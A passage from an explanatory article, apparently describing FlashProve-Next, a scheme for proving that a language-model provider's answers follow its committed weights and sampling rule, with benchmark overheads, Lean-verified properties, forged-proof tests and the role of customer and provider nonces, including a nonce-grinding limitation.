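| Qwen3-4B | 6 | RTX 6000D | 4.6 minutes | 8 MB | 7 seconds |

The first proof covered a text of only 152 tokens, including the prompts and the hidden reasoning, and took about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer. The second took about 103 times as long as generating its answer, but it used a faster card, fewer checks and a newer proof method, so the improvement has several causes. The run with Qwen3-4B shows that the software can handle a larger model, but it checked only two tokens. If a problem affected half the tokens, two checks would miss it one time in four.

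Proving takes too much computation for a provider to prove every answer. Song suggests committing to all of them and proving about 1%, which would roughly double the total computation. The provider also has to commit to the weights once per model. For Qwen3-0.6B, this took about a minute and a half, and the accompanying proof took an hour.

The overhead is much lower while the model is answering. The new sampling rule reduced the speed of Qwen3-0.6B by 3.8 to 7.2%, and the 32-bit arithmetic reduced it by 1.2 to 2.7%. Recording the internal values initially cut the speed by 53 to 85%. A later version, tested on Qwen3-4B, copies the values without making the graphics card wait. It reduced the speed by 1.2% with one short request at a time and by 13% with eight long ones.

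### What Lean has checked

Song wrote 28 modules of proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For sampling, they prove that

- the one-token test gives the same result as the top-p cut-off;
- the certain and possible tokens correctly bracket the set that any server within the error limits would use;
- the check always accepts an honest token from such a server;
- the random-point comparison catches a wrong mask with the stated probability;
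- the numbers of checks in the threshold table are sufficient, and one fewer would not be.

These proofs cover the mathematical design. Song has not proved in Lean that the program generating the zero-knowledge proofs implements this design correctly, or that the newer, faster proof method hides everything it should. The formula for the provider's choice within the band is proved only on paper. The error limits for graphics processors rest on measurements, which found no false rejections among about 3.8 million blocks and rows of calculations on five models.

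Song also tested the software with 33 forged proofs and responses, some with false sampling data or false masks, and the verifier rejected all of them.

### Why the provider has its own nonce

The random numbers for an answer depend on the secret key, the customer's nonce and the provider's nonce. The customer's nonce prevents the provider from reusing an old answer and its valid proof. The provider's nonce protects the model from the customer.

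The provider supplies a fresh 256-bit number for each request, so the noise differs every time, whatever the customer sends. Without this number, a customer could send the same nonce with many slightly different prompts, get the same noise each time, and learn about the hidden logits by watching when the chosen token changed. The provider doesn't use a simple counter because customers could use it to tell how many requests the service was handling.

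But the proof doesn't show that the provider used the first nonce it drew. The provider sends the nonce with the first piece of the answer, so it can try many nonces beforehand and pick the one that gives the answer it prefers, just as it could with seeds. That answer follows the committed rule at every step, so neither more checks nor a narrower band would reveal the selection.

Song lists this grinding among the attacks that FlashProve-Next does not prevent. A provider could rule out grinding by committing to its nonces before any requests arrive, as in the two-party scheme in the previous section. The noise would still differ between requests, but the provider would have only one valid nonce for each request.
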